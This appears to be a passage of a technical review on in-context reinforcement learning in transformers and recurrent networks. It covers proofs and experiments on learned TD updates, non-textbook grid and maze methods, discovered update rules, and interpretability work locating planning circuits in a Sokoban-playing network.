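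With one-hot features, a network of L layers can therefore take account of only the next L rewards. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a sequel from 2025, proves that when the input describes the environment completely, the error is at most γᴸ times the largest value of any state. With γ at 0.9, this bound is 73 per cent of that value for three layers and about 4 per cent for thirty.

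Another difference is that a textbook TD agent keeps its estimates and corrects them after each new step, while the transformer starts with all coefficients at zero each time it runs and applies every update to the whole record. Its estimates can improve with experience, but only because the record gets longer.

### What training produced

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training would find them, the researchers generated tasks from Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a line of states, one or two places at a time. Each task had ten states, with new random transition probabilities, rewards and features. Each state had only four features, so an estimate with four coefficients usually could not match the values of all ten states exactly.

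The network's input was 30 transitions and a query. Its three layers shared the same two 9×9 matrices, P and Q, and training could change every entry. The outer algorithm, also TD, moved the network's prediction for one state towards the reward plus 0.9 times its prediction for the next state. This procedure did not specify how the network should compute its predictions.

After training on 4,000 tasks, which took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, the matrices closely matched the theorem's. P had one large entry, in the bottom-right corner. Q had entries of about −1 along the diagonal of one block and about +1 along the diagonal of another, and its other entries were near zero. These values are averages over 30 runs. The researchers first rescaled the matrices to make them comparable, which is harmless because the overall scale affects only the size of the TD steps.

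The same network could have run a different algorithm, the residual gradient method, which uses the same error as TD but multiplies it by φ − γφ′ instead of φ. In the two-state example, TD corrects the error at the first transition by raising the value of state 0 to 0.9. The residual gradient method does this too, but it also lowers the value of state 1 from 1 to 0.19. With smaller steps it can still reach the right values, though less directly. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that the network could run this method if two more blocks of Q were filled in, but training left those blocks close to zero.

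They compare this outcome with the history of the field, in which researchers came to prefer TD after trying the alternatives. The network had a much narrower choice. Its input already paired each state with the next one, with the next state's features multiplied by γ, so computing a TD error took little more than a subtraction. An agent that receives a plain stream of observations and rewards would first have to learn to arrange them this way.

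The result held up under several changes to the experiment. Networks with two or four layers learned the same pattern. The researchers also trained networks on tasks based on CartPole, in which a pole is hinged to a moving cart. Gravity, the masses and the length of the pole varied between tasks, and the network received 250 transitions. The weights again matched the theorem's, with some noise. But a random policy pushed the cart and the rewards were random, so the network was not learning to keep the pole upright.

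When the three layers had separate weights, the network's predictions were still very similar to TD's, but the block of Q that handles next states faded in the deeper layers. This is expected in the last layer, where the block has no effect on the output because only the query's entry matters and the query has no next state. The researchers suggest that separate layers take on slightly different roles. Their networks with softmax attention also made predictions close to TD's, but for these they compared only the behaviour, not the weights.

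A recurrent network with three layers of four units, given the same kind of training, produced a different result. Its errors fell during training but rose at test time when it received more transitions, so it had not learned to use the record. The paper proves that a recurrent network without nonlinear units cannot run TD at all, because it can only add up weighted inputs and TD has to multiply parts of the input together. The trained network's failure is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general, though, because four units per layer are very few and the larger recurrent networks that Duan and colleagues trained did improve with experience.

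### When the tasks do not vary

In-context TD did not appear when every task had the same dynamics or the same features. Wang, Blaser and colleagues mention this in one sentence, without measurements, but the finding fits the broader argument that varied tasks favour an inner learner.

The two-state example suggests a reason. If state 0 always leads to state 1, the value of state 0 is its own reward plus 0.9 times the reward in state 1. A network can store this formula in its weights and fill in the rewards from the record, so it doesn't need to pass estimates back from one state to another. If the transitions change with every task, no fixed formula works, and the network must learn from the record which state follows which.

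Fixed features may allow a similar shortcut. If the same list of numbers always describes the same state, the network can learn to treat each state separately. When the features are new in every task, the network needs a rule that works for any features, such as TD.

### Discovered or copied

The outer algorithm was also TD, so the network might have copied it. *Towards Provable Emergence* tested this by training some networks with Monte Carlo targets instead. A Monte Carlo method adds up the discounted rewards that actually follow a state and moves the prediction for that state towards the total. Unlike TD, it never uses the estimate for the next state.

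The researchers used 30 layers with shared weights, 20,000 tasks and 20 runs for each kind of training. Both kinds produced the same TD weights, with similar small deviations from the ideal pattern, so the network had not copied its inner algorithm from the outer one. This sort of Monte Carlo training is ordinary prediction with the total reward as the correct answer, so the outer algorithm did not need to be an RL method in any strong sense. The important factors were that the network had to predict values in environments it had not seen and that its architecture made TD a good way to do so.

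Much other work on in-context reinforcement learning does train networks to copy an existing RL algorithm. In this supervised pretraining, researchers run the algorithm on many tasks and record its whole learning history, from its first poor attempts to mastery. They then train a network to predict each recorded action from everything that came before it. Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced this method as algorithm distillation. Because the recorded agent improves over time, the network can predict the agent's later actions only if it also predicts the improvement. On a new task, the network's own actions then improve while its weights stay frozen.

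Reinforcement pretraining instead rewards the network for good actions or accurate value estimates, without specifying how it should produce them. The recurrent networks of 2016, AdA and the TD transformer were all trained this way.

A network trained by algorithm distillation may well run a learning algorithm, but it would do so because it was trained to imitate one. The agents that adapted to reversed bandits were trained this way, so they show that a network can acquire a learning algorithm from examples of learning, not that it would find one when trained only on reward. *Towards Provable Emergence* calls the success of supervised pretraining unsurprising and cites a proof by Licong Lin and colleagues that networks pretrained this way learn to behave like the algorithm that produced the records.

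Either RL or imitation can produce the better learner. According to the same paper, Denis Tarasov and colleagues improved on algorithm distillation by about 30 per cent when they trained the network with an RL objective. But imitation worked better on Duan and colleagues' largest bandit problems.

### What the proofs establish

A network may be able to represent an algorithm that training would never find. Training may also be unlikely to reach certain weights, even if it would have no tendency to leave them. There is a complete proof that the TD transformer's weights can represent TD, but the proofs about training are much more limited.

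Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that a certain set of weights is invariant, meaning that the average training update keeps the weights in the set once they are there. The set includes weights that run TD but also others, and the researchers did not prove that training ever brings the weights into it. They assumed that features are independent of the dynamics and have a symmetric distribution.

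The proof covers only one-layer networks, where TD is barely recognisable. All the coefficients start at zero, so the first update is a sum of features weighted by rewards and doesn't use the estimate for the next state. When the researchers trained one-layer networks, the part of Q that handles next states disappeared. Passing value back from one state to another requires at least two layers, and the paper has experiments on such networks but no proof about their training.

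*Towards Provable Emergence* extends the theory to deep networks. It proves that, for both TD and Monte Carlo training, the TD weights are a global minimiser of a training loss, the size of the average weight update. This loss cannot be negative, and for the TD weights it approaches zero as the number of layers grows.

This is weaker than it sounds, because any weights at which the average update is zero are also global minimisers. All-zero weights are one example in the original network, where training can change every entry. The gradient for P is zero because Q is zero, and vice versa, so the weights never change. The theorem excludes this case by fixing some of the weights in advance. It shows that the average update does not move the network away from the TD weights, but not that training will reach them.

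The theorem also assumes an unusually informative input, a record that lists every state once with the average features of the state that follows it. This gives the network complete information about the dynamics. Computing values from such information is dynamic programming, and each layer performs one sweep of it on this input. The trained networks also worked on records of sampled transitions, which the theorem does not cover, and their errors shrank as the record grew.

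Two papers from 2026 remove some of these restrictions. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, studied a network with a single layer that runs many times. Each step in its chain of thought is a column of numbers containing the current coefficients, rather than the text a language model usually writes before it answers. The network adds the column to its input, reads it on the next run, and performs another TD update, so extra steps can replace extra layers.

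They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each step until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record. Doubling that length roughly halves the floor, measured in squared error. In ten training runs, with 16 steps per task and every weight free to change, the learned matrices again came close to the predicted pattern.

Their proof that these weights are a global minimiser uses records that all come from one environment under one policy. Yet Wang, Blaser and colleagues found that in-context TD did not emerge when the dynamics never varied. The two results do not contradict each other, because the networks have different designs, but together they suggest that knowing some weights are a global minimiser may be of little help in predicting what training will produce.

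*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that softmax attention, the kind practical transformers use, can run a new variant of TD. This variant updates each state's value by a weighted average of the TD errors in the record, giving more weight to transitions from similar states. The input no longer contains the next state's features. Instead, a fixed operation copies each state's estimated value, multiplied by γ, to the preceding column, so the network still does not have to learn which state follows which.

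Their proof that the estimates converge requires very concentrated attention. With γ at 0.9, at least 95 per cent of the attention for each state has to fall on earlier visits to that state. The training evidence is also weaker than for linear attention. The researchers did five runs, fixed some of the weights so that the network could not overwrite its input, and displayed matrices from the point in training that best matched the theory.

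### From values to actions

The comparable evidence for algorithms that also improve a policy comes from networks that learned by imitation. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) prove that one layer of linear attention can perform an update of either an actor-critic method or SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. The network's input includes the current coefficients and a record of 20 steps, and its output is the new coefficients.

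During training, the researchers computed the correct SARSA or actor-critic update for each record and penalised the network for any difference from it. This training does not test whether the network would find SARSA by itself, but it allows a stronger theorem. If the weights start close enough to a correct solution and the training tasks are varied enough, training converges to a correct solution at an exponential rate. Liang and Lai describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. The theorem does not cover more distant starting points, although training from small random weights succeeded in their experiments.

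The researchers tested the trained networks as learning algorithms on 100 new environments with nine states and four actions. At each step, they used the network's coefficients to choose actions, collected a new record and gave it to the network. Rewards rose quickly and stayed close to those of the hand-written algorithms. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike anything in its training.

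Q-learning is harder to represent because it requires the value of the best next action, even if the agent took a different one. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) uses two layers. The first uses softmax attention to average the values of the possible next actions, giving more weight to higher values, and the second performs the update. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the average favours higher values. As the temperature approaches zero, the average approaches the maximum that Q-learning uses.

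These networks also learned by imitating the correct update. After training on 46.4 million tasks, they chose the same best action as Q-learning almost every time. In the worst case near a solution, however, the number of training steps needed grows with the fifth power of one over the temperature, so halving the temperature takes about 32 times as many steps. With a fixed amount of training, networks at low temperatures favoured the best action less sharply than they should have.

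In both papers, much of the algorithm remains outside the network. An ordinary program stores the coefficients between updates, turns them into actions and prepares the next input. For Q-learning, the program also supplies the features of every possible next action and restricts attention so that the network compares each transition only with its own alternatives. For the actor-critic method, the input includes a precomputed measure of how each action's probability depends on the policy's parameters. When Liang and Lai replaced this measure with the raw features used to calculate it, the network no longer learned the exact update for the policy.

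## Learned methods that match no textbook algorithm

The TD transformer could implement only a few methods, and Liang and Lai's networks were trained to copy a known one. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) placed fewer constraints on a transformer. They trained it to output the best action in unfamiliar environments, without specifying an algorithm, and then traced how it computed its answers. They found neither TD learning nor standard path planning.

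### New grids and branching mazes

The network is an ordinary transformer with three layers. Its context is a record of exploration by a mostly random walker, followed by a query containing the agent's current state. Each entry in the record holds a state, an action, the next state and the reward. During training, a program given the environment's structure supplies the best action for the query, and the network learns to predict it.

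The network receives each state as a list of ten random numbers. The lists are new in every environment, so the weights cannot store the list for the goal or any other state.

One set of environments consists of open 5×5 grids. The layout stays the same, but the appearance of the cells and the position of the reward change. The other set consists of mazes shaped like family trees, with up to seven levels and a reward at the end of one branch. The agent can move to the parent, left child or right child of its current position, or stay where it is. Each training maze is missing some branches. The test maze, which is not used in training, is complete and has 127 positions.

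In new grids, the frozen transformer earned close to the maximum return once its record contained a single reward, even from cells at least six steps away. Fang and Rajan compared it with two Q-learning agents, which trained on the same record until their estimates stopped changing. One was a neural network that had to work out which list of numbers represented which place. The other avoided this step by keeping a table with an entry for each state. The transformer earned more than both agents in the grids and the mazes.

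The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it had practised on many similar environments, while the Q-learners started from nothing. In the mazes, the table-based Q-learner did about as well as the transformer from positions the walker had visited before finding the reward, but worse from positions visited only after the last reward. If the walker finds the reward, returns to a junction and enters another branch, the record includes the move into the branch but no move back, so Q-learning has no value to pass to positions inside it. The transformer had learned from its practice that moving to the parent undoes a move to a child.

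The network also took shortcuts in the grids. When the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took the shortest route in more than 60 per cent of tests, often through cells the walker had never entered. Random choices would have produced the shortest route 2 per cent of the time. A table of action values has no learned values for unvisited cells, so the network must have been using information about grids in general.

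### Testing for values and plans

If the network were running a model-free algorithm such as TD, its activations at the query should contain the value of the current state. Fang and Rajan looked for this value with linear decoders, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. They defined the value as γ raised to the number of moves to the goal.

In the grids, the decoders predicted this value well, but they predicted a similar quantity based on straight-line distance even better. With γ at 0.8, a cell two steps to the right of the goal and a cell diagonally next to it both have a value of 0.64, because each is two moves away. The diagonal cell is closer in a straight line, so it scores 0.73 on the second quantity. The agent cannot move diagonally, so that quantity is the wrong one for choosing actions. Its better fit suggests that the network represented positions in space.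 A decoder can estimate values from positions whether or not the network uses those values, so the decoders' success does not establish that the network learned a value function.

In the mazes, the decoders worked well only with γ at 0.4, where the value falls to 0.004 six moves from the goal. That signal is useless across a maze where the goal can be twelve moves away. With γ at 0.8, which would give a usable signal, the decoders explained at most 53 per cent of the variation.

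To test for planning, Fang and Rajan assumed that an agent planning a route has to consult the places along it. They first measured how much each entry in the record contributed to the network's preference for the best action. To do this, they blanked out the recorded actions, restored them gradually and added up the effects. Entries near the agent and near the goal contributed most, and those in between contributed little or nothing.

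They then blocked the query's attention to every entry involving a particular state, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the network's choice became. Blocking intermediate states made almost no difference, so the network could pick the right first step without looking up the rest of the route.

These ablations test only the computation at the query. Entries in the record also attend to earlier entries, and any route-finding there would be finished before the query uses the result. The ablations are therefore evidence against planning at decision time, but not against planning in advance.

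### A direction and a marked path

In the grids, the network places the states on a map and moves the agent straight toward the goal. By the second layer, a linear decoder could recover the agent's row and column with a combined error of less than one cell, and could also recover the angle from the agent to the goal. If the agent is in column 1, row 2, and the goal is in column 5, row 4, the goal lies about 27 degrees above the horizontal, so the agent steps right.

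Interventions support this account. Blocking attention to entries near the agent or the goal damaged the network's choices when done in the second layer, where the angle first becomes readable, but not in the first or third. How the map forms is less certain. Entries attend mostly to entries from nearby cells in the first layer and more widely in the second. Fang and Rajan infer from this that the network joins neighbouring steps before building a whole map.

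The method for the mazes relies on their tree structure. The best move is to a child only at the six positions on the path from the root to the reward, not counting the reward. At the 120 positions off the path, the best move is to the parent. An agent therefore needs to know only whether it is on the path and, if so, which child to move to.

The network marks the entries in its record that lie on this path. At the query, it looks for marked entries that involve its current position and takes the left or right turn they indicate. If it finds none, it moves to the parent. The network's choices were unaffected when the researchers let the last layer attend only to marked entries for the current position, but got worse when they let it attend only to unmarked ones. When they removed all rewards from the record, the network moved to the parent everywhere except at the root.

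According to Fang and Rajan, the marks spread outwards from the reward as entries exchange information. This is the least secure part of the account, because they infer it from which marks a decoder can read at each layer, not from an intervention. They conclude that the network falls outside the usual division into model-free and model-based learning. But if the marks do spread this way, the maze method is closer to a textbook algorithm than that conclusion suggests, because dynamic programming and TD learning also spread value by working backwards from a reward through recorded steps. The network seems to keep the backward pass but store only a yes-or-no mark, which is enough in a tree.

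### Where the methods should fail

Both methods rely on facts that held in every training environment. The researchers did not change those facts, but doing so would very likely make the methods perform worse.

If there were a wall between the agent and a goal two cells to its right, the angle would still point right, so the agent would keep walking into the wall. If the edges of the grid were joined, so that stepping off the left side brought the agent back on the right, a goal in column 5 would be one step to the left of an agent in column 1 of the same row. An agent that follows the angle would instead take four steps to the right. Q-learning would find the way around the wall and the step across the edge, given a record that contained them.

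In the mazes, the network's method works only if every passage can be used in both directions, so one-way doors would cause errors. The network chose equally well when it could read only the entries in which the walker was moving away from the goal, so it must reverse those steps to find the way back. Its default of moving to the parent would also fail in a maze with loops, where the shortest route need not include any move to a parent.

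A textbook algorithm needs more data because it doesn't assume any of this. The transformer's assumptions make it fast after one reward, but they would also likely make it fail at a wall.

### What supervised training leaves open

Fang and Rajan trained their transformer by giving it the correct actions, rather than by reinforcement learning from rewards. It never acted during training, so it never had to explore, and it was not trained to output a value estimate. The recurrent agents of 2016 were, because their outer algorithm was an actor-critic method, and that training encourages a network to represent values. The absence of a value function in the transformer is therefore weak evidence about networks trained on reward.

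In theory, this kind of supervised training, called decision pretraining, should produce Thompson sampling or its more general form, posterior sampling, if the network is large enough and has enough data. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on bandits in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* by checking for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

Records containing the same evidence must lead to the same action probabilities, so the order of the pulls, for example, should not matter. The agent also should not expect its own action probabilities to rise or fall on average. Suppose it gives arm B a 0.6 chance of paying, and would choose B next with probability 0.8 after a win and 0.3 after a loss. Before the pull, its probability of choosing B must be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

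The trained transformers failed both tests, even when they earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling. Decision pretraining normally teaches a network to predict only actions, so the researchers had to add reward predictions to run the second test. Designing the network to be insensitive to order did not remove the failures. The networks' scores alone would have suggested that they matched posterior sampling exactly. They may still be close to it, because a statistical test can detect small but systematic deviations.

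Other work suggests that training on reward could have produced a different method. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to judge one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. Supervised networks almost always settled into a steady pattern of activity while the signal lasted. Networks trained by reinforcement learning often settled into a rhythmic one, especially when the signal was ambiguous, although both kinds could reach high accuracy. The task involved no learning from rewards within an episode, so the result shows only that the training algorithm can affect the solution a network learns.

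The choice of reward also affects which method a network learns. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained transformers by reinforcement learning to identify a hidden target, using tools that gave noisy clues at a cost. Transformers rewarded only for the final answer learned different rules for choosing tools than those rewarded for intermediate steps. The researchers compared these rules with known algorithms in situations where those algorithms disagree. They point out that this comparison finds the closest match among the candidates but does not identify the algorithm inside the network.

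### Fast learners that learn in a different order

Signs that the way a network is trained to learn differs from ordinary learning go back to at least 2019. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared networks that learn one problem by changing their weights with recurrent networks whose weights were frozen after training on many such problems. It tested whether the frozen networks learn along the same course, only faster.

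In one experiment, the networks had to learn how a set of inputs determines a set of outputs. Such a relationship can be split into components with stronger or weaker effects on the output. An ordinary network learns the stronger ones first, and it took about nine times as long to learn a component that was 50 times weaker. The frozen network took only 1.05 times as long, and it needed roughly a thousandth as many examples overall as the ordinary network.

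A network of the same recurrent design, trained on a single problem, learned the components in the ordinary order, so the design did not cause the difference. Rabinowitz found the same contrast with wavy curves, where ordinary networks learn slow waves before fast ones, and with bandits in which the best arm depends on a visible cue. He also compared the results on the regression problems with Bayesian inference, which, given the right prior, also learned everything more or less at once.

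The prior also limited what the network could learn. A network trained on curves made of certain frequencies did not respond at all to other frequencies in a new curve, however many points it was given. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent would eventually have learned them. The outer algorithm was the same kind of gradient descent, but the inner learner it produced had different biases and could learn only a narrower range of curves.

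In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) asked what agents like those of Duan and colleagues carry from one run to the next. They built a control agent and erased its memory after every run, but from the second run on they told it which task it was facing.

In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. In a corridor with the goal at one end or the other, both searched for the goal on the first run and went straight to it on the second. Alver and Precup conclude that the ordinary agent's activity serves as a belief about which task it faces, and that learning consists of updating this belief.

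With only two possible tasks, however, there was nothing else to learn, so this result was almost certain. The interpretation is more useful for explaining failures elsewhere, such as the cited case of a simulated ant robot that had trained to run forwards and could not adapt to running backwards, a task outside the range of its beliefs.

The grid-solving transformer partly fits this description. It has to infer which list of numbers belongs to which cell and where the goal is, but its weights already encode the shape of the grid and how to cross it.

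### Searching for the update rule itself

In all these cases the inner algorithm works with frozen weights. Other research uses optimization to find rules for changing weights, which could replace a hand-designed outer algorithm. This bears on the same question because the optimization can produce either a familiar RL method or a different one.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, describes a search for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Nothing in the setup required a value function, but after training on a few toy environments, the predictions came to encode something like one. The learned rule updated them by bootstrapping, which means moving an estimate towards later estimates, as TD does. The rule also worked on a number of Atari video games.

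*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) applies this approach on a much larger scale. Its learned rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs the loss, the quantity that the agent's weight updates are meant to reduce. Many agents learn with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The researchers then estimate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjust the meta-network to improve that performance, and repeat.

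The search first ran on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule then trained new agents in other sets of games, with different images and actions, and matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. Adding more varied environments to the search made the rule stronger. The rule worked across a much wider range of environments than any inner algorithm with frozen weights in the experiments above, but a DiscoRL agent has to train its weights in each new environment instead of adapting within a few attempts.

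Much of DiscoRL is familiar because the researchers put it there. They specified that an agent would have a policy, make predictions and improve both by gradient steps on a loss. They left open what some of the predictions would mean. These came to anticipate large rewards in the fairly near future, which is related to what a value function does, and also how uncertain the agent's policy would be later on, which a standard value function does not track. The search could therefore find new kinds of predictions within this established framework, but it could not leave the framework.

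*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) takes the opposite approach, instructing language models not to use TD errors, bootstrapping or actor-critic designs. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote and recombined update rules as computer code over ten generations. After further tuning, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms such as PPO on several common benchmarks, so TD is not the only way to get good results on problems of this size. But the language models had presumably read the RL literature, so they were not starting from nothing. And because TD was prohibited, the experiment cannot show whether the search would have avoided it otherwise.

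### Where optimization tends to end up

The grid-solving transformer did better than Q-learning on the same data by using a different method. This is a counterexample to the idea that RL methods are simply the best way to learn from reward, so any sufficiently strong optimization should arrive at them. The 2020 search supports that idea, because it produced a value function and bootstrapping even though its predictions were not specified in advance.

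The cases differ partly in how much the environments in each had in common. The grids always had the same shape, and the network used a compass bearing. The training mazes varied in shape, though all were trees, and there the network apparently worked backwards from the reward. The TD transformer learned its method only when the dynamics varied between tasks. An update rule that has to work for many different games can rely on even less shared structure. On this reading, passing value back from state to state is the method that remains useful when an optimizer can assume almost nothing else about the environment, and shared structure allows methods that need less computation.

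The cases are few, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. For example, the TD transformer had to predict values, while the maze network had to predict actions. A direct test would be to train Fang and Rajan's transformer on randomly connected environments with one-way passages, where neither a bearing nor a default move would help, then repeat the training with rewards in place of correct answers. Networks can also learn to plan when the rules are fixed. Researchers have found planning in agents trained by reinforcement learning on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the rules never change but each level needs its own sequence of moves.

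## Planning found inside agents trained without a planner

In Sokoban the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the level is lost. The rules never change and the whole board is visible, so an agent that has mastered the rules has nothing to learn from rewards in a new level. It only has to work out which moves solve the level, so Sokoban tests optimal control rather than learning. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems stays fast as the puzzles grow.

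### A network that benefits from waiting

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban with an ordinary actor-critic method. They gave the networks no model of the game and no search procedure. They trained the networks on 900,000 levels with four boxes each, then tested them on new levels.

Their most successful design was a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores a short list of numbers for every square and updates it from the lists for that square and its neighbours, using the same rule everywhere. The standard version runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Information can spread across the board over these nine successive updates, and a few shortcuts carry summaries further.

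After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without memory solved 96 per cent, and a network designed to imitate dynamic programming solved 56 per cent. DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent when the board had seven boxes instead of four.

The researchers also made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change during these steps, so the network had more time to compute but no new information. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the board-shaped hidden state did not improve when given the extra steps.

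Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time, and DRC did all three. But a collection of heuristics that takes several rounds of computation to settle on a move might also do better with more rounds. To rule this out, researchers had to look for plans inside the network.

### Reading the plan

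Under the definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a planning agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" starts from the guess that a DRC network stores its plan square by square. For each square, the paper asks from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers are known only after the episode ends, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.

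The researchers trained linear decoders, or probes, to predict the answers from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had already computed much of what it would later do. When they drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had a gap.

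The routes took time to appear. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions improved over those ticks. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. In some levels the network first formed a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are selected cases and do not show how often it does so.

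The evidence that the plans affect behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then changed the network's activations by adding the pattern that the probes associated with "never" on the short route and, on the first square of the long route, the pattern for the direction that led into it. They left the network to fill in the rest of the long route.

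When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 28 per cent for random patterns of similar size. In levels where the choice was between two routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random patterns. The box interventions were less reliable in the first layer, where they worked in 56 per cent of levels, compared with 32 per cent for random patterns.

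The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from waiting. This is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve early in training and so correlate with one another. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracked the benefit over a longer period of training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network became able to solve medium levels without the extra time. The trained network had also learned to pause by itself before acting, and its plan changed faster during these pauses.

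### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and traced much of the procedure in the weights of a DRC network. They did not need probes because they could read individual parts of the hidden state directly.

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will later be pushed to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 such path channels, covering movements of the boxes and of the agent. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen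 path channels reduced it by 41 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

The network extends routes using kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a channel's value at one square affects nearby squares at the next update. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 8, so the box has to be pushed right from each of squares 1 to 7. In an idealised version of the network, the box activates the "right" channel at square 1, and the target activates it at square 7. At each update, one kernel copies the activation one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left. The two segments meet at square 4 after three updates, whereas extending the route from the box alone would take six.

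Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so the network turns a route only when necessary.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, erasing the last few squares until another branch can take over. To test this, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall instead of finding the correct way round. In a larger sample of cases where part of a plan was fading next to a square with a negative value, the same change stopped the fading 85 per cent of the time in channels for the distant future, but only 49 per cent of the time in channels for the next ten or so steps, where negative values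 also have other uses.

One such use is to settle conflicts. If a box could go either down or right from its square, the channels for those two directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. Removing the connections between the channels left both routes active. Only pushes in the near future compete this way, so the network can store a later push from the same square in a separate long-term channel until the earlier push is over.

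The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In the main network, the suppression between directions was in place after about 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of its training.

The mechanism also explains why waiting helps the agent. A route can grow only a limited distance per move, so on a difficult board the agent may have to act before the two ends have met.

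### How complete a planner it is

Taufeeque and colleagues list what a search algorithm needs, and their network has a version of each part.

| Part of a planner | What the network has | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of future states | Maps of where boxes and the agent will move, for the near and distant future | About a fifth of the channels have no known meaning |
| Transition model | Kernels that encode the change of position from each move, and negative values for impossible moves | Covers only part of the game's rules |
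| Rule for what to explore next | Extends routes from both ends, straight ahead before turning | Can favour a worse route because it has fewer turns |
| Evaluation | Positive activation from targets, negative from obstacles | Does not register the length of a route |
| Choice between options | Stronger directions suppress weaker ones | Favours some directions over others when routes are equally good |

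Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a network that had fully learned this objective should choose short routes. The network usually does, but only because it tends to finish drawing a short route first. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose last stretch was straight. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

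The procedure can still count as optimal control. Breadth-first search, a standard way of finding shortest paths, also explores outward at an even rate and accepts the first route that reaches the goal, without comparing lengths. Giving it a half-finished long route would mislead it too. But the network would probably do badly if some squares carried a larger penalty than others, because it selects routes only by how soon they connect.

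Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as having both search and an internal objective. The evidence for search is good, since the network builds alternative plans, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. The objective is less clear. The researchers compare the path activations to a Q function, because they spread information about success and failure and are used to choose between moves. But the same activations are also the plan, and no score represents the network's preference for short routes. A reader who requires an explicit objective could reasonably call this a borderline case.

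It is also a counterexample to part of Vendrov's argument that search would waste a network's fixed supply of steps and memory. The search runs on every square at once, using a few small kernels, and the hidden state preserves the unfinished plan from one move to the next. Sokoban levels, though, resemble the randomised mazes that Vendrov treated as a possible exception.

The procedure depends heavily on the match between the network and the game. Every move in Sokoban shifts something by one square, and DRC's updates also pass information between neighbouring squares. On boards much larger than those used in training, the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares, leaving the plan incomplete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 fixed this in some levels as large as 40 by 40, but larger factors could make the activations chaotic. The account also leaves out what determines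 when the network switches from one box to another, and why moving the agent by one square sometimes makes the plan worse.

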